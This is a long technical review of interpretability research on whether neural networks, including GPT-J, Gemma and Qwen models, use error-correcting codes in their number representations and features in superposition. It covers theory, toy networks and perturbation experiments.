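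"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" used activation patching to test whether models use a helix to represent numbers when they add. GPT-J was first run on a problem such as 23 + 45, and its activation for 23 was stored. It was then run on a problem with a different first number, and that number's activation was replaced with the stored one to measure how much the logit for 68 rose. At the best layer, the full activation raised the logit by 8.34. A helix with nine components raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for the nine directions in which the activations vary most and 3.09 for a polynomial of the same size. Removing the helix's directions from the activation did about as much damage as removing the whole activation.

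In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of both numbers to the last token. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and later feed-forward layers turn it into logits. The researchers could not isolate how the network combines the two helices. The helix of the sum explains less of Llama's behaviour than of GPT-J's, so Llama may partly use another method.

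Kantamneni and Tegmark conjecture that the models use circles as a "robust, error correcting code". To support this, they examined how accurate GPT-J would be if it only added positions along a line. The best line fits the numbers from 0 to 99 very well, with an R² of 0.997. Yet adding two positions on it gave the right answer to less than 20% of problems with answers below 100, while GPT-J got more than 80% right.

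By a rough calculation, an R² of 0.997 leaves a typical error of about 1.6 in the estimate of each number. If the errors are independent, the sum of two estimates is typically off by 2.2 and is within half a unit of the right answer only about one time in six.

A line is too imprecise, but circles could provide the needed precision without correcting any errors. Kantamneni and Tegmark compare them to decimal digits, which people prefer to slide rules. Decimal digits are precise because each has only ten well-separated values, but they are not an error-correcting code, since changing one digit of 47 gives another valid number. The helix does have some redundancy, because the circles with periods 2 and 5 together determine the last digit, which the circle with period 10 also represents.

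### What the mistakes suggest

If the model chooses the nearest codeword, its mistakes should mostly be codewords close to the correct one. With equal weight on the four circles and none on the line, which separates numbers that are far apart, an answer that is off by 10 scores 0.95 because it differs from the correct answer only on the circle with period 100. An answer with a wrong last digit scores at most 0.38.

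GPT-J's errors fit this pattern. When it gives a wrong number, the number is 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether it was failing to carry, but it was not significantly more likely to answer 10 too low when the last digits added up to more than 10. The circles therefore seem to be a badly spaced code that protects the last digit well and the tens digit poorly.

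Multiplication errors in some models also suggest unequal protection. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five small models on nearly 17,000 problems. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct one in 92.7% of cases, against about 44% by chance. This could be explained by the model representing parity on a circle with period 2, where odd and even are as far apart as possible. But two other Qwen models showed a much weaker effect, and the Llama and Gemma models showed none. The study also covered only outputs, so the link to circles is a guess.

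In longer sums, some errors seem to be ones that no code could prevent. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers in *The Shape of Addition*. They propose that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. If the columns to the right add up to 0.98 of a carry, a little noise can push the estimate above 1, and the digit comes out one too high. The true quantity can lie arbitrarily close to a threshold, so the allowed values have no gap between them that a decoder could use to correct the noise.

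Wen and colleagues also found that simple classifiers could often read the right digit from the model's activations when the model itself gave a wrong one. They corrected some of these errors by comparing two such readings. The activations therefore contain redundant information that the model does not fully use, and the researchers had to supply part of the decoder.

### Periodic patterns are not enough

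Periodic number representations are so common that finding one is little evidence of a code. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found strong periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, in older word embeddings, and in how often each number appears in the training text. They also trained several networks on the same text and tested whether a linear classifier could read a number's last digit from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored at chance even though its period of 10 was stronger than the transformer's.

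The average positions of the ten digits were far apart in the LSTM, but numbers with the same last digit were scattered so widely that the groups overlapped. A code requires distances that are large relative to the noise, which the strength of a period alone does not measure.

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, went further and changed the representations. They report that making the representations more regular can reduce arithmetic errors, which shows that their shape affects the answer. However, according to Bolton and colleagues, the method steered the model towards targets based on the known right answer, so it does not show that the model can correct itself.

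No published experiment seems to have tested Kantamneni and Tegmark's conjecture by adding noise to the circles. An experimenter could disturb one circle in the helix of the sum and follow it through the later layers. Suppose the answer is 47 and the model adds up cosines with equal weights. If the experimenter removes the circle with period 2, 47 should still score highest. If the experimenter reverses that circle, so that it indicates an even number, 46 and 48 each score 0.78 and 47 scores only 0.50. A model that still answered 47 would be doing more than adding up cosines, and seeing later layers turn the circle back to "odd" would be direct evidence of a decoder.

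## Correcting interference between overlapping features: theory and small networks

The networks that learn addition make errors mainly when something disturbs them, whereas a network with features in superposition always has interference. A single layer can tolerate this, but a network that keeps computing new features from old ones needs some way to stop the interference from building up.

### How interference builds up

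Suppose an activation vector with 1,024 dimensions represents 16,384 features along random directions. Two random directions in this space typically have an inner product of about 1/√1024, or 0.03, with a random sign. If four features are active, each with strength 1, reading an inactive feature adds up four of these overlaps, so the result typically differs from 0 by √4 × 0.03, or about 0.06. The active features read close to 1, so they are easy to identify.

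If the next layer reads all 16,384 features and writes each reading along a new random direction, it copies the errors along with the signal. Each of the 16,380 inactive features contributes only about 0.06, but together they outweigh the four active ones. The typical error rises to 0.27 after this step and to 1.1 after another, which is larger than the signal. When there are many more features than dimensions, each step multiplies the error by roughly √(m/d), where m is the number of features and d the number of dimensions.

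A threshold prevents this. If the layer sets readings below 0.5 to 0 and readings above 0.5 to 1, it writes only the four active features, and errors in the next layer are again about 0.06. But the network has to apply the threshold early, because once the errors have reached 0.27, nearly 500 inactive features will pass the threshold along with the four active ones.

A linear step can't remove the interference, because a linear map that leaves 1 unchanged also leaves 0.06 unchanged. It can avoid increasing the interference by rotating the whole space, but then it computes nothing new. For the smallest case, in which two features share a single dimension, Shi and colleagues report that the best linear decoder explains only half of each feature's variance, whereas a decoder with a ReLU explains nearly all of it if the features are sparse enough.

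Applying a threshold to each feature separately would take at least 16,384 neurons, and the layer would lose the advantage of superposition. The difficult part is correcting the interference with fewer neurons than features.

### Logical AND with shared neurons

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) proposed that networks can compute with features in superposition as well as store them, and used absolute value as its test case. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) developed a theory for features that are either on or off. The basic task is to compute the logical AND of every pair of m features when at most s are on at once.

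One neuron can compute the AND of two binary features, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 only if both inputs are 1. With a separate neuron for each pair, 1,000 features would require 499,500 neurons. In the shared version, each neuron adds up a random subset of the features and subtracts 1. To find the AND of two features, the next layer averages all the neurons whose subsets include both.

Suppose 20 neurons read both feature 1 and feature 2, and one of them also reads feature 7. If only features 1 and 2 are on, all 20 neurons output 1, so the average is 1. If only feature 1 is on, the average is 0. If features 1 and 7 are on, one neuron outputs 1 and the average is 0.05 instead of 0. This error is interference, and it stays small because the other 19 neurons read other features instead of feature 7.

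For a given accuracy ε, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of log m, but the power in the proof is eight. For 1,000 features, log⁸ m is about five million, ten times the number of pairs, so the guaranteed saving appears only for much larger m. If the inputs are also in superposition, the theorem requires about √m/ε² neurons, up to logarithmic factors. The paper's abstract gives the weaker figure of m^(2/3).

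A trained network need not use this arrangement. *Compressed Computation* (2025) studies a small model of the same task and describes the model's circuits as dense, whereas the subsets in Hänni and colleagues' construction become sparse as the layer widens.

Hänni and colleagues prove that even an untrained ReLU layer with random weights allows a linear readout of every pairwise AND, if the layer is wide enough. An analyst could therefore find thousands of such features in a network that doesn't use them. So being able to read a feature from the activations is weak evidence that the network has learned to represent it.

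### The error-correction layer

Each AND layer leaves small errors, which could grow exponentially if a network consisted only of such layers. Hänni and colleagues therefore put an error-correction layer between them:

1. Each feature has a codeword, which is a random set of about √(d/s) of the layer's d neurons. Each neuron in the set has a random sign, +1 or −1.
2. The layer reads every feature, multiplies the feature's codeword by the reading, and adds the result to the neurons.
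3. It rounds the total in each neuron to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2.

ReLUs can do the rounding. For example, 3 × [ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3)] is 0 when x is at most 1/3 and 1 when x is at least 2/3. Eight ReLUs per neuron cover the range from −2 to 2 and remove any error smaller than 1/3.

Suppose a neuron belongs to the codeword of one active feature, with sign +1, and to the codewords of many inactive ones. Without interference, its total would be 1. If errors in the readings push the total to 1.15, rounding brings it back to 1. If two active features share the neuron, its total should be 2, 0 or −2, and rounding preserves those values. The total can fall outside the range from −2 to 2 only if three or more active features share the neuron, which is rare because the codewords are sparse.

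The layer saves neurons because it rounds d totals instead of m readings. It works as long as the errors in each total stay below 1/3. Each neuron belongs to about m/√(sd) codewords, and the reading errors combine with random signs. If only a few features are active, each reading is off by about 1/√d, so the error in a neuron's total is about

(1/√d) × √(m/√d) = √(m/d^1.5).

This is small only if m is well below d^1.5, the number of features the full construction can handle, up to logarithmic factors. By alternating AND layers with correction layers, a network of width d can imitate a logical circuit with about d^1.5 features at each step. The circuit can have very many steps, and the network needs two layers for each. The result holds for all but a negligible fraction of the inputs that keep the circuit sparse.

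The corrected activations still contain interference because codewords share neurons. The layer brings the error back to roughly √(s/d) each time, so errors keep appearing but don't accumulate, as in von Neumann's bundles of wires.

The construction has identifiable codewords and a decoding step. But Hänni and colleagues designed it by hand, and it needs very wide layers. In the example with 1,024 dimensions, each codeword would have 16 neurons and each neuron would belong to 256 codewords. Reading errors of 0.06 would add up to about 1 in each neuron, far too much for rounding to remove. With about a million dimensions, two million features and four active at once, the total error would be about 0.06. Other proportions might work better in small networks, because the theorem leaves logarithmic factors open.

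Rounding also requires features that take only a few distinct values. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may have continuous features, and that it is unknown whether a significant fraction of features are sparse. They add that their way of looking at networks "could turn out to be thoroughly confused". The theory predicts that a network with such correction steps should barely respond to small disturbances of its activations. Experiments on large language models have since tested this prediction.

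### How many features a layer can compute

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, derive a limit on any such construction. They consider a fixed architecture that, with suitable parameters, can compute any list of m′ pairwise ANDs. Different lists require different parameters, so the parameters must contain enough bits to distinguish all possible lists.

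For example, 1,000 input features form 499,500 pairs. An ordered list of 10,000 of these pairs takes about 189,000 bits to specify. At eight bits per parameter, this requires almost 24,000 parameters, which is about the size of a square weight matrix for a layer of 154 neurons. In general, the parameters need on the order of m′ log m′ bits, and the network needs at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons. Adler and Shavit show that a similar limit applies even if the network is allowed to be wrong on some inputs.

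Adler and Shavit's construction comes close to this limit. It groups the ANDs by how many outputs each input affects, a quantity they call feature influence. When every input affects only a few outputs, the network routes the inputs to overlapping groups of neurons associated with particular outputs. They say that later work found the same technique in small networks trained by gradient descent. The construction computes its outputs exactly, so no error passes from one step to the next.

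| Task for a layer of width n | Number of features, ignoring constants | Growth when n rises from 1,000 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Storing features with small overlaps | exponential in n | enormous |
| Computing with correction layers (Hänni and colleagues) | n^1.5, up to logarithmic factors | about 32-fold |
| Computing pairwise ANDs (Adler and Shavit's construction) | n²/log² n | about 56-fold |
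| Upper limit for computing pairwise ANDs | n²/log n | about 75-fold |

The single AND layer described earlier doesn't break the upper limit, even though it computes about m²/2 outputs with far fewer than m neurons. It always computes the AND of every pair, so its parameters don't have to specify which ANDs to compute. The vectors that read out each pair are also outside the layer.

The upper limit on computing comes from counting parameters and would apply even if there were no interference. The large gap between storing and computing therefore need not result from correcting interference, and it doesn't measure how much of a network's width goes towards redundancy.

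### A small network with an unintended shortcut

These constructions show that a network can compute in superposition, but not that training leads to it. In 2025 Braun and colleagues introduced a small network that seemed to have learned to do this. It has 50 ReLU neurons and appears to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, most of which are zero at any time. Its average loss per feature was lower than the 0.0833 that a network would get by computing 50 of these functions perfectly and ignoring the rest.

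Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced this advantage to a detail of the design. The network first writes its 100 inputs along random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions. A residual connection carries this vector past the neurons and adds it to their output. The directions overlap slightly, so reading the vector back gives x − Mx instead of the original inputs x, where the matrix M contains the overlaps. Since the network has to output ReLU(x) + x, the neurons must supply

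ReLU(x) + Mx.

The second term compensates for the interference in the residual path, so in one sense the network learned to correct interference. But because the overlaps are fixed, it can learn a correction specific to them without assigning codewords or computing 100 separate ReLUs.

Bhagat and colleagues tested this by changing M. Without M, the network no longer beat the loss of 0.0833 on sparse inputs. A random M restored the advantage, which grew as the typical size of M's entries increased to about 0.03. A network trained with M also reverted to the higher loss as soon as they continued training it without M.

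They also computed a set of weights from M alone, which gave a loss below 0.0833 but above that of the trained network. Part of the trained network's behaviour therefore remains unexplained, which is presumably why the paper's title includes "probably". Stefan Heimersheim, one of the paper's authors, had also worked on the original model.

### A codebook over fifty neurons

In July 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim published a version that avoids the shortcut, in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. They removed the residual connection and changed the loss from the average squared error to the average fourth power of the error. Each of the 100 inputs is active with probability 0.02, so two are active on average, and active inputs take values between −1 and 1.

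Penalizing the fourth power of the error instead of its square changes which compromise is best. Suppose a network can either compute one feature perfectly and miss another by 1, or miss both by 0.8. The squared errors add up to 1 in the first case and 1.28 in the second, so the network does better to ignore one feature. The fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.82, so it does better to share the error.

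As expected, when trained with squared error, the network learned half the features and ignored the rest. With the fourth power, it learned all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about 1/28 that of a network that computes only half of them. Networks trained with the other exponents above 2 that the researchers tried, from 2.5 to 8, also spread the error evenly.

The weights from the inputs to the neurons form two distinct groups, around 0.34 and −0.02. The large weights connect each feature to five to seven neurons, which make up its codeword, and each neuron belongs to the codewords of 10 to 12 features. If a single input is 0.5, the neurons in its codeword receive about 0.17 each and the others about −0.01, which the ReLU turns into zero. If the input is −0.5, its codeword neurons receive −0.17 and correctly output zero.

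To test whether the codeword identifies the feature, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations that one feature produces onto the codeword neurons of another. They did this for every pair of features with codewords of equal length. In 100% of cases, the strongest output was the feature whose neurons had received the activations.

This is the most literal codebook found so far in a network trained by gradient descent. It can be written as a table with 100 rows of 50 zeros and ones, and in the swap test, moving activations from one row's neurons to another's changes the answer as expected from the table. The evolved Boolean networks also had visible codewords, but only two or three per answer. The swap test provides less evidence than its perfect score suggests, though, because the result was almost guaranteed by how closely the output weights mirror the input weights and how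 similar in size the activations within a codeword are.

The spacing of the codewords is more informative. Two codewords share only about half a neuron on average. To test whether this spacing matters, the researchers simplified the network to use one value for all large input weights, one for all small ones, and one overall scale for the output. They then replaced the trained codewords with others.

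| Codewords in the simplified network | Loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Trained codewords | 1.13 |
| Random, five neurons each | 1.90 |
| Random, five neurons each, every neuron used equally often | 1.67 |
| Random, then rearranged to reduce overlaps | 1.36 |
| Equal use and reduced overlaps | 1.12 |

The trained codewords do much better than random ones and about as well as ones the researchers deliberately spaced out. So training seems to have found a well-spaced set, and it hardly matters which well-spaced set is used.

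However, the network has no separate error-correction layer. Its ReLUs remove the small negative inputs, but when two active features share a neuron, the neuron passes on their combined activity. The output weights invert the input weights as well as a linear map can. The network limits the remaining interference by shrinking all its outputs to about 81% of their correct values, which reduces false activity in inactive features but makes active ones less accurate.

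Two five-neuron codewords that share one neuron differ in eight of the 50 positions. If no pair were closer, a decoder that chose the nearest codeword could identify a single active feature even with three neurons wrongly switched on or off. The actual decoder is linear, so silencing one of a feature's five neurons should reduce that feature's output by about a fifth. The right feature would probably still have the strongest output, but the decoder would not restore it to its full value. The researchers did not report testing this.

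Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim see a resemblance to the sparse random codes of Hänni and colleagues, but leave open whether correction layers appear in deeper networks. Their inputs vary continuously, so the rounding step in that theory would destroy information here. They also mention concurrent work by Gibson, in which a small network that only has to identify which inputs are active also learned binary codes. That task leaves more room for correction because the exact values of the inputs don't matter.

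It is also unclear how far these results apply to language models, which are trained to predict the next token rather than to minimize the fourth power of an error. For a larger network with 1,000 features and 500 neurons, the researchers checked only that the error was spread evenly and did not look for codewords.

### Why well-spaced directions are weak evidence

In a large model, nobody can list the codewords this way, so it is tempting to look at the spacing of feature directions instead. If F features share d dimensions, any linear readout that gives each active feature its correct value also picks up some interference. The average squared interference is at least

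W = (F − d) / (d(F − 1)).

Three directions in a plane, 120° apart, reach this floor exactly. Each pair has an inner product of −1/2, whose square is 1/4, and W is also 1/4 for F = 3 and d = 2. Researchers have taken closeness to the floor as a sign that training finds efficient arrangements.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, show that this is weak evidence because random directions also come close to the floor. In the example with 16,384 features and 1,024 dimensions, reading along each random direction gives an average squared interference only about 7% above the floor. With the best linear readout, the random arrangements they measured came within 0.05% of it.

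The reason is a quantity called leverage, h, which measures how much of a feature's direction the other features leave free. The leverages of all features always add up to d. With the best linear readout, the ratio of the interference to the floor is

R = d / (F(F − d)) × (Σ 1/h − F).

This ratio is 1 exactly when all leverages are equal. With four features in two dimensions, equal leverages of 0.5 give R = 1. Leverages of 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 give R = 1.19, because one feature overlaps less with the rest and the other three overlap more with each other. Random directions are drawn the same way for every feature, so in a large space their leverages are nearly equal without any training.

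Borobia and colleagues then measured 40 sets of directions from published models. Most came from sparse autoencoders trained on language models, and the rest were feed-forward weight matrices. All 40 were farther from the floor than random directions, with ratios between 1.006 and 1.20. When the researchers trained autoencoders in the same way on a language model with random weights, the ratios were only 1.004 to 1.007. Training the language model therefore made the spacing less even, the opposite of what one would expect if even spacing were a sign of learning.

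They also calculated how many features can be active before at least one can no longer be recovered reliably with a linear readout and a threshold. The published sets reached this limit with 4 to 40 fewer active features than random directions did. This is a worst-case measure, so it doesn't show that features are hard to recover in normal use.

In small networks that Borobia and colleagues trained, squared error gave ratios between 19 and 32, while the fourth-power loss gave 1.0002, about the same as random directions. By the worst-case measure, however, the networks trained with the fourth-power loss tolerated more active features than untrained ones. This advantage shrank from 42% in the narrowest networks to 18% in the widest, which had 400 neurons. Training can therefore improve a code in ways that the distance from the floor doesn't measure.

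The ratio doesn't reflect such differences because it is an average over all features, whereas guaranteed error correction depends on the closest pair. If two of the 16,384 features in the example had identical directions, they would be impossible to tell apart, but R would change by less than 0.001%. A better test is to replace the learned directions with random ones and measure how much worse the network does at its task, as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did with their codewords.

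## Perturbation tests in large language models

Researchers can look for error correction in a large language model without knowing its codewords. They change an activation in an early layer by a known amount, let the rest of the model run as usual, and measure how much the activations in later layers or the output change.

### Activation plateaus in GPT-2

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, took two predictions from the theory of error correction in superposition:

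- Small disturbances of an activation that comes from real text should hardly affect the output. Such a range of disturbances is an activation plateau.
- The plateau should end sooner in the direction of a feature than in a random direction.

They assumed that roughly 100 of some 20,000 features are active at a time. A random disturbance spreads over very many features and changes each one too little to cross a threshold. A disturbance of the same size concentrated on a few features should cross it much earlier.

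Heimersheim and Mendel ran GPT-2 small on ten-token pieces of web text and changed the last token's activation after the first layer. In one version, they rotated the activation towards another direction while keeping its length the same. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and disturbed predictions. The divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. This is a large disturbance, because at that angle the component perpendicular to the original activation is 64% as long as the whole activation.

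When Heimersheim and Mendel perturbed artificial activations instead of real ones, the output began to change immediately. They drew the artificial activations at random, with the same mean and covariance (how much the coordinates vary, and how they vary together) as real ones. The plateau therefore depends on starting from an activation that real text produces. But the artificial activations do not occur in training, and the model could behave erratically there for many reasons. Heimersheim and Mendel acknowledged that the result might only mean that "GPT2 is weird if you go off distribution".

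The theory also suggests that any realistic combination of features should have a plateau around it. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built artificial activations from the features that sparse autoencoders find. Even those built to resemble real activations in their statistics and geometry lacked the plateaus. Either the autoencoders' features are not the ones the model uses, or a plateau depends on more than which features are active.

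### A flaw in the comparison of directions

To test the second prediction, Heimersheim and Mendel used the direction from one real activation to another as a substitute for a feature direction, and compared it with the direction to an artificial activation. The plateau ended sooner when the perturbation pointed toward the real activation.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a problem with these directions. The direction from activation a to activation b is b − a, so a step along it adds some of b and removes some of a. The experiment therefore partly measured the effect of weakening a. Lee and Heimersheim replaced b − a with the difference between two unrelated activations and repeated the test in the middle of GPT-2 small on about two million tokens. The new directions had less effect on the output, and the gap between real and artificial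 directions almost disappeared. Heimersheim then added a note to the earlier report saying he was less confident in its result on sensitive directions. The evidence for plateaus does not depend on this comparison.

The results also depend on how the random directions are chosen. Random directions that follow the covariance of real activations have much more effect than those drawn uniformly. Every set of sparse-autoencoder directions that Lee and Heimersheim tested had more effect than uniform random directions, but whether a set had more effect than covariance-matched ones depended on the autoencoder. Autoencoders that describe each activation with fewer features had directions with stronger effects. So a direction can seem unusually influential merely because it points where activations normally vary.

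### Stable regions

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, examined what happens past the edge of a plateau. They took two prompts that differ only in the last token, recorded that token's activation after the first layer for each, and moved from one activation to the other in small steps. In one pair, the first prompt was "The house at the end of the street was very", after which the model predicts "quiet", and the second replaced "very" with "in", after which it predicts "a". In Qwen2-0.5B, the output stayed close to that of the first prompt, jumped partway along, and then stayed close to that of the second. The researchers call the areas where the output barely changes stable regions.

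For prompts with similar meanings, such as one about a cloud of mist and another about a cloud of dust, the output changed at a steady rate. Janiak and colleagues conclude that both prompts lie in the same region. This fits poorly with a decoder that has one codeword per region, which would give the same output for both prompts. In larger Qwen2 models, similar and dissimilar pairs behaved more alike. The researchers suggest that more capable models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts.

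They also tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts on models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were steeper in larger models and became steeper during training, while models with random weights showed almost steady change. The regions therefore come from training, not from the architecture alone. GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models gave similar results, but Gemma did not, and the paper does not explain why.

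Stable regions are much larger than polytopes, the cells into which the on–off states of individual neurons divide the activation space. Along a path across one region boundary, hundreds or thousands of units in the last feed-forward layer of Qwen2-0.5B changed sign, so the boundary does not come from a single neuron's threshold.

Experiments on GPT-2 Large suggest what produces the plateaus. Each layer makes the flat parts flatter and the jump steeper, so the number of layers between the disturbance and the measurement matters most. Holding the attention layers' output constant along the path makes little difference, but doing the same to the feed-forward layers removes the plateaus completely. A version of the model without layer normalisation has almost the same plateaus.

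This agrees with the construction of Hänni and colleagues, in which a layer of neurons with thresholds corrects errors. But feed-forward layers do much of a transformer's nonlinear processing, so other explanations of the plateaus would probably also involve them.

### Comparing a direction with a mixture

After the problem with the 2024 comparison, the second prediction needed a better test. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, compare each of two directions with mixtures of the two. They look for what they call feature-specific error correction, which means that the model suppresses disturbances in general but stays responsive along feature directions. Their procedure has four steps:

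1. They rotate the last token's activation in an early layer, usually layer 2, towards one direction. They keep its length the same and record how far the activation in the second-to-last layer moves.
2. They find the angle at which this movement passes a threshold and treat it as the end of the plateau. The threshold is half the largest movement that the less responsive of the two directions can produce.
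3. They do the same for the other direction and for a range of mixtures.
4. They fit an exponent, q here and p in their paper, that describes how the angle depends on the mixture.

None of the directions has a component along the starting activation. Rotation also removes the same share of that activation for every direction, which avoids the earlier flaw. The response curves are medians over 30 short prompts.

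The underlying model assumes that the response depends on

Σ w_i |v_i|^q,

where v_i is the part of the disturbance along direction i and w_i is the model's sensitivity to that direction. Suppose that the two directions end the plateau at angles α₁ and α₂ on their own. A mixture with proportions cos φ and sin φ then ends it at the angle α for which

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)^q + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)^q = 1.

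In the simplest case, two directions are equally sensitive, and a disturbance of size 1 along either one ends the plateau. An equal mixture of size 1 has a component of about 0.71 along each direction. If q = 2, the squares add up to 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the mixture also ends the plateau at size 1. An unequal mixture with components 0.6 and 0.8 does too, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The model then responds only to the overall size of the disturbance, so its response is the same for the two original directions and their mixtures.

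If q = 3, the cubes add up to only 0.35 + 0.35, or about 0.71, so the plateau continues. It ends when the mixture reaches a size of 1.12. In general, the plateau ends when an equal mixture reaches a size of 2^(1/2 − 1/q).

| Exponent q | Size at which an equal mixture ends the plateau | Angle, if each direction alone ends it at 30° |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 30.0° |
| 2.21 | 1.03 | 31.1° |
| 2.42 | 1.06 | 32.1° |
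| 3 | 1.12 | 34.1° |
| no upper limit | 1.41 | 45.0° |

In the last row, each direction has an independent threshold, and a mixture of directions has an effect only when at least one component crosses its own threshold.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that error correction in superposition needs q above 2. With q = 2, the response is a quadratic form, which has at most as many independent directions as the space has dimensions, so it cannot single out more features than that. Unequal sensitivities are another problem. If two directions have weights of 4 and 1, an equal mixture produces 2.5 in the sum above, while the weaker direction alone produces only 1.

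A value slightly above 2 reduces this second problem but does not solve it. With q = 2.42, the same mixture still produces 2.16. The fitted exponent does not reflect such differences because the fit first scales each direction by its own sensitivity.

### Results for candidate features and controls

The most direct candidates for features are contrastive directions. To get a gender direction, the researchers averaged the differences between a model's activations for matched prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They made 33 directions, for fourteen concepts, ten natural languages and nine programming languages, and used the 318 pairs of directions that overlap little. MELBO, another source of candidates, searches for directions that change later activations as much as possible.

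| Directions tested in Gemma-2-9B | Mean q | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 |
| Most active sparse-autoencoder features | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 |
| Control: averaged differences between unrelated prompts | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 |
| Control: directions in which activations vary most | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 |
| Control: random directions | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 |

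The control that uses unrelated prompts is the most informative. The researchers built these directions like the contrastive ones, from the same number of differences, but the paired prompts have no concept in common. The directions therefore follow the covariance of real activations, which Lee and Heimersheim had found to matter, yet q is close to 2. MELBO provides the weakest support among the candidates. Its interval almost reaches 2 and overlaps those of all three controls, and the method selects directions for their large effects.

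Random directions should give a value near 2 even in a model that favours its features. A random direction has a small component along each of thousands of features, and the sum of the q-th powers of those components is nearly the same for every random direction of a given length. The response then depends only on the size of the disturbance.

The effect is consistent but small. At q = 2.42, an equal mixture of two directions ends the plateau at a size only about 6% larger than either direction alone. At q = 2.30, the median for contrastive directions, the difference is less than 5%. Mixing more directions should make the effect easier to see, but the published tests use only pairs. If the formula holds for k equally sensitive directions, their equal mixture ends the plateau at k^(1/2 − 1/q) times the size for one direction. For ten directions and q = 2.42, that is 22% larger.

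For contrastive directions, the result also holds in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. The mean stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 when the researchers changed the layers, threshold, measure of response and source of the text. Gemma-2-9B has plateaus in these experiments, although Janiak and colleagues had named Gemma as an exception.

In another check, they took 40 contrastive pairs and gradually turned each direction towards a random one. The exponent q fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0, which suggests that it depends on the contrastive direction itself and not on some other part of the procedure.

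The internal response also seems to correspond to a change in behaviour. In a forum reply, Ferreira da Silva describes steering a Qwen3 model from English towards Mandarin. About 80% of the output tokens were in Mandarin at a rotation of roughly 20°, close to the peak of the internal response. The output and the later activations began to change at about the same angle.

The results for sparse autoencoders are harder to interpret. In earlier experiments on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, disturbances along the autoencoders' feature directions usually had to be as large as random ones to produce a similar response. The newer test gives the autoencoder directions a q of 2.28. These results are compatible, because a direction can have more effect than its mixtures without being unusually sensitive. But Heimersheim and Mendel originally predicted that features would be more sensitive than random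 directions, and the autoencoder directions in the earlier experiments mostly were not.

Heimersheim took part in all the studies of plateaus and stable regions described so far, and no independent group seems to have repeated the mixture test.

### A denoising network with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tried the method on a small network whose features are known. The network, designed by Dmitry Vaintrob, one of Hänni's co-authors, has 1,024 neurons and between 4,096 and 16,384 features. Each input has two active features with a strength of 1, plus random noise on every feature. The network has to return the input without the noise.

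Each neuron adds up a random selection of the features with random signs and applies the function tanh³ to the result. This function suppresses small values much more than large ones. Reducing the input from 1 to 0.2, a factor of 5, reduces the output from 0.44 to 0.008, a factor of 57. The same connections then carry the neurons' outputs back to the features. The researchers did not train these connections, but chose their number and two scale factors to keep the error low.

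Along the true feature directions, q was between 3 and 3.4, and was highest in the network with the most features per neuron. It fell towards 2 as the researchers turned the directions away from the features. When the tested directions had an inner product of about 0.8 with the true ones, q was 2.3 to 2.6, similar to the values in language models. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore think their candidate directions may only approximate the language models' real features, for which q would be higher.

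This is possible, but the small network differs from a language model in its depth, on-or-off features and unusual activation function, and the researchers put little weight on the exact values. The experiment mainly shows that the test can detect feature-specific suppression in a network designed to have it. It doesn't rule out other causes of a q above 2.

Error correction also need not fail where the plateau in this test ends. In the network with 8,192 features, the response passed the threshold when an inactive feature reached a strength of about 4.2, more than four times that of a normal active feature. An equal mixture of two features had to reach 4.7, and a random disturbance 5.9. But the noise in a normal input, added up over all the features, has a typical length of about 16. Disturbances that pass the threshold can therefore be smaller than the noise the network is supposed to remove.

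### What else could produce plateaus

Lawrence Chan, another of Hänni's co-authors, questioned whether the 2024 experiments revealed much about superposition. He argued that similar results should appear in any model that behaves correctly and represents features as directions. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random disturbance hardly changes the activation along the directions that later layers read, while a disturbance along those directions changes it a lot. Heimersheim replied that this does not explain how the model stays insensitive. He thought the results still required some kind of error correction, though not necessarily the kind proposed in the theory of superposition.

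The mixture test partly answers Chan. If later layers responded linearly to the activation, the squared size of their response would be a quadratic form and q would be exactly 2. Even a nonlinear network normally responds almost linearly to very small disturbances, so a value above 2 has to come from its response to larger ones. But error correction is only one of many kinds of nonlinearity that could have this effect.

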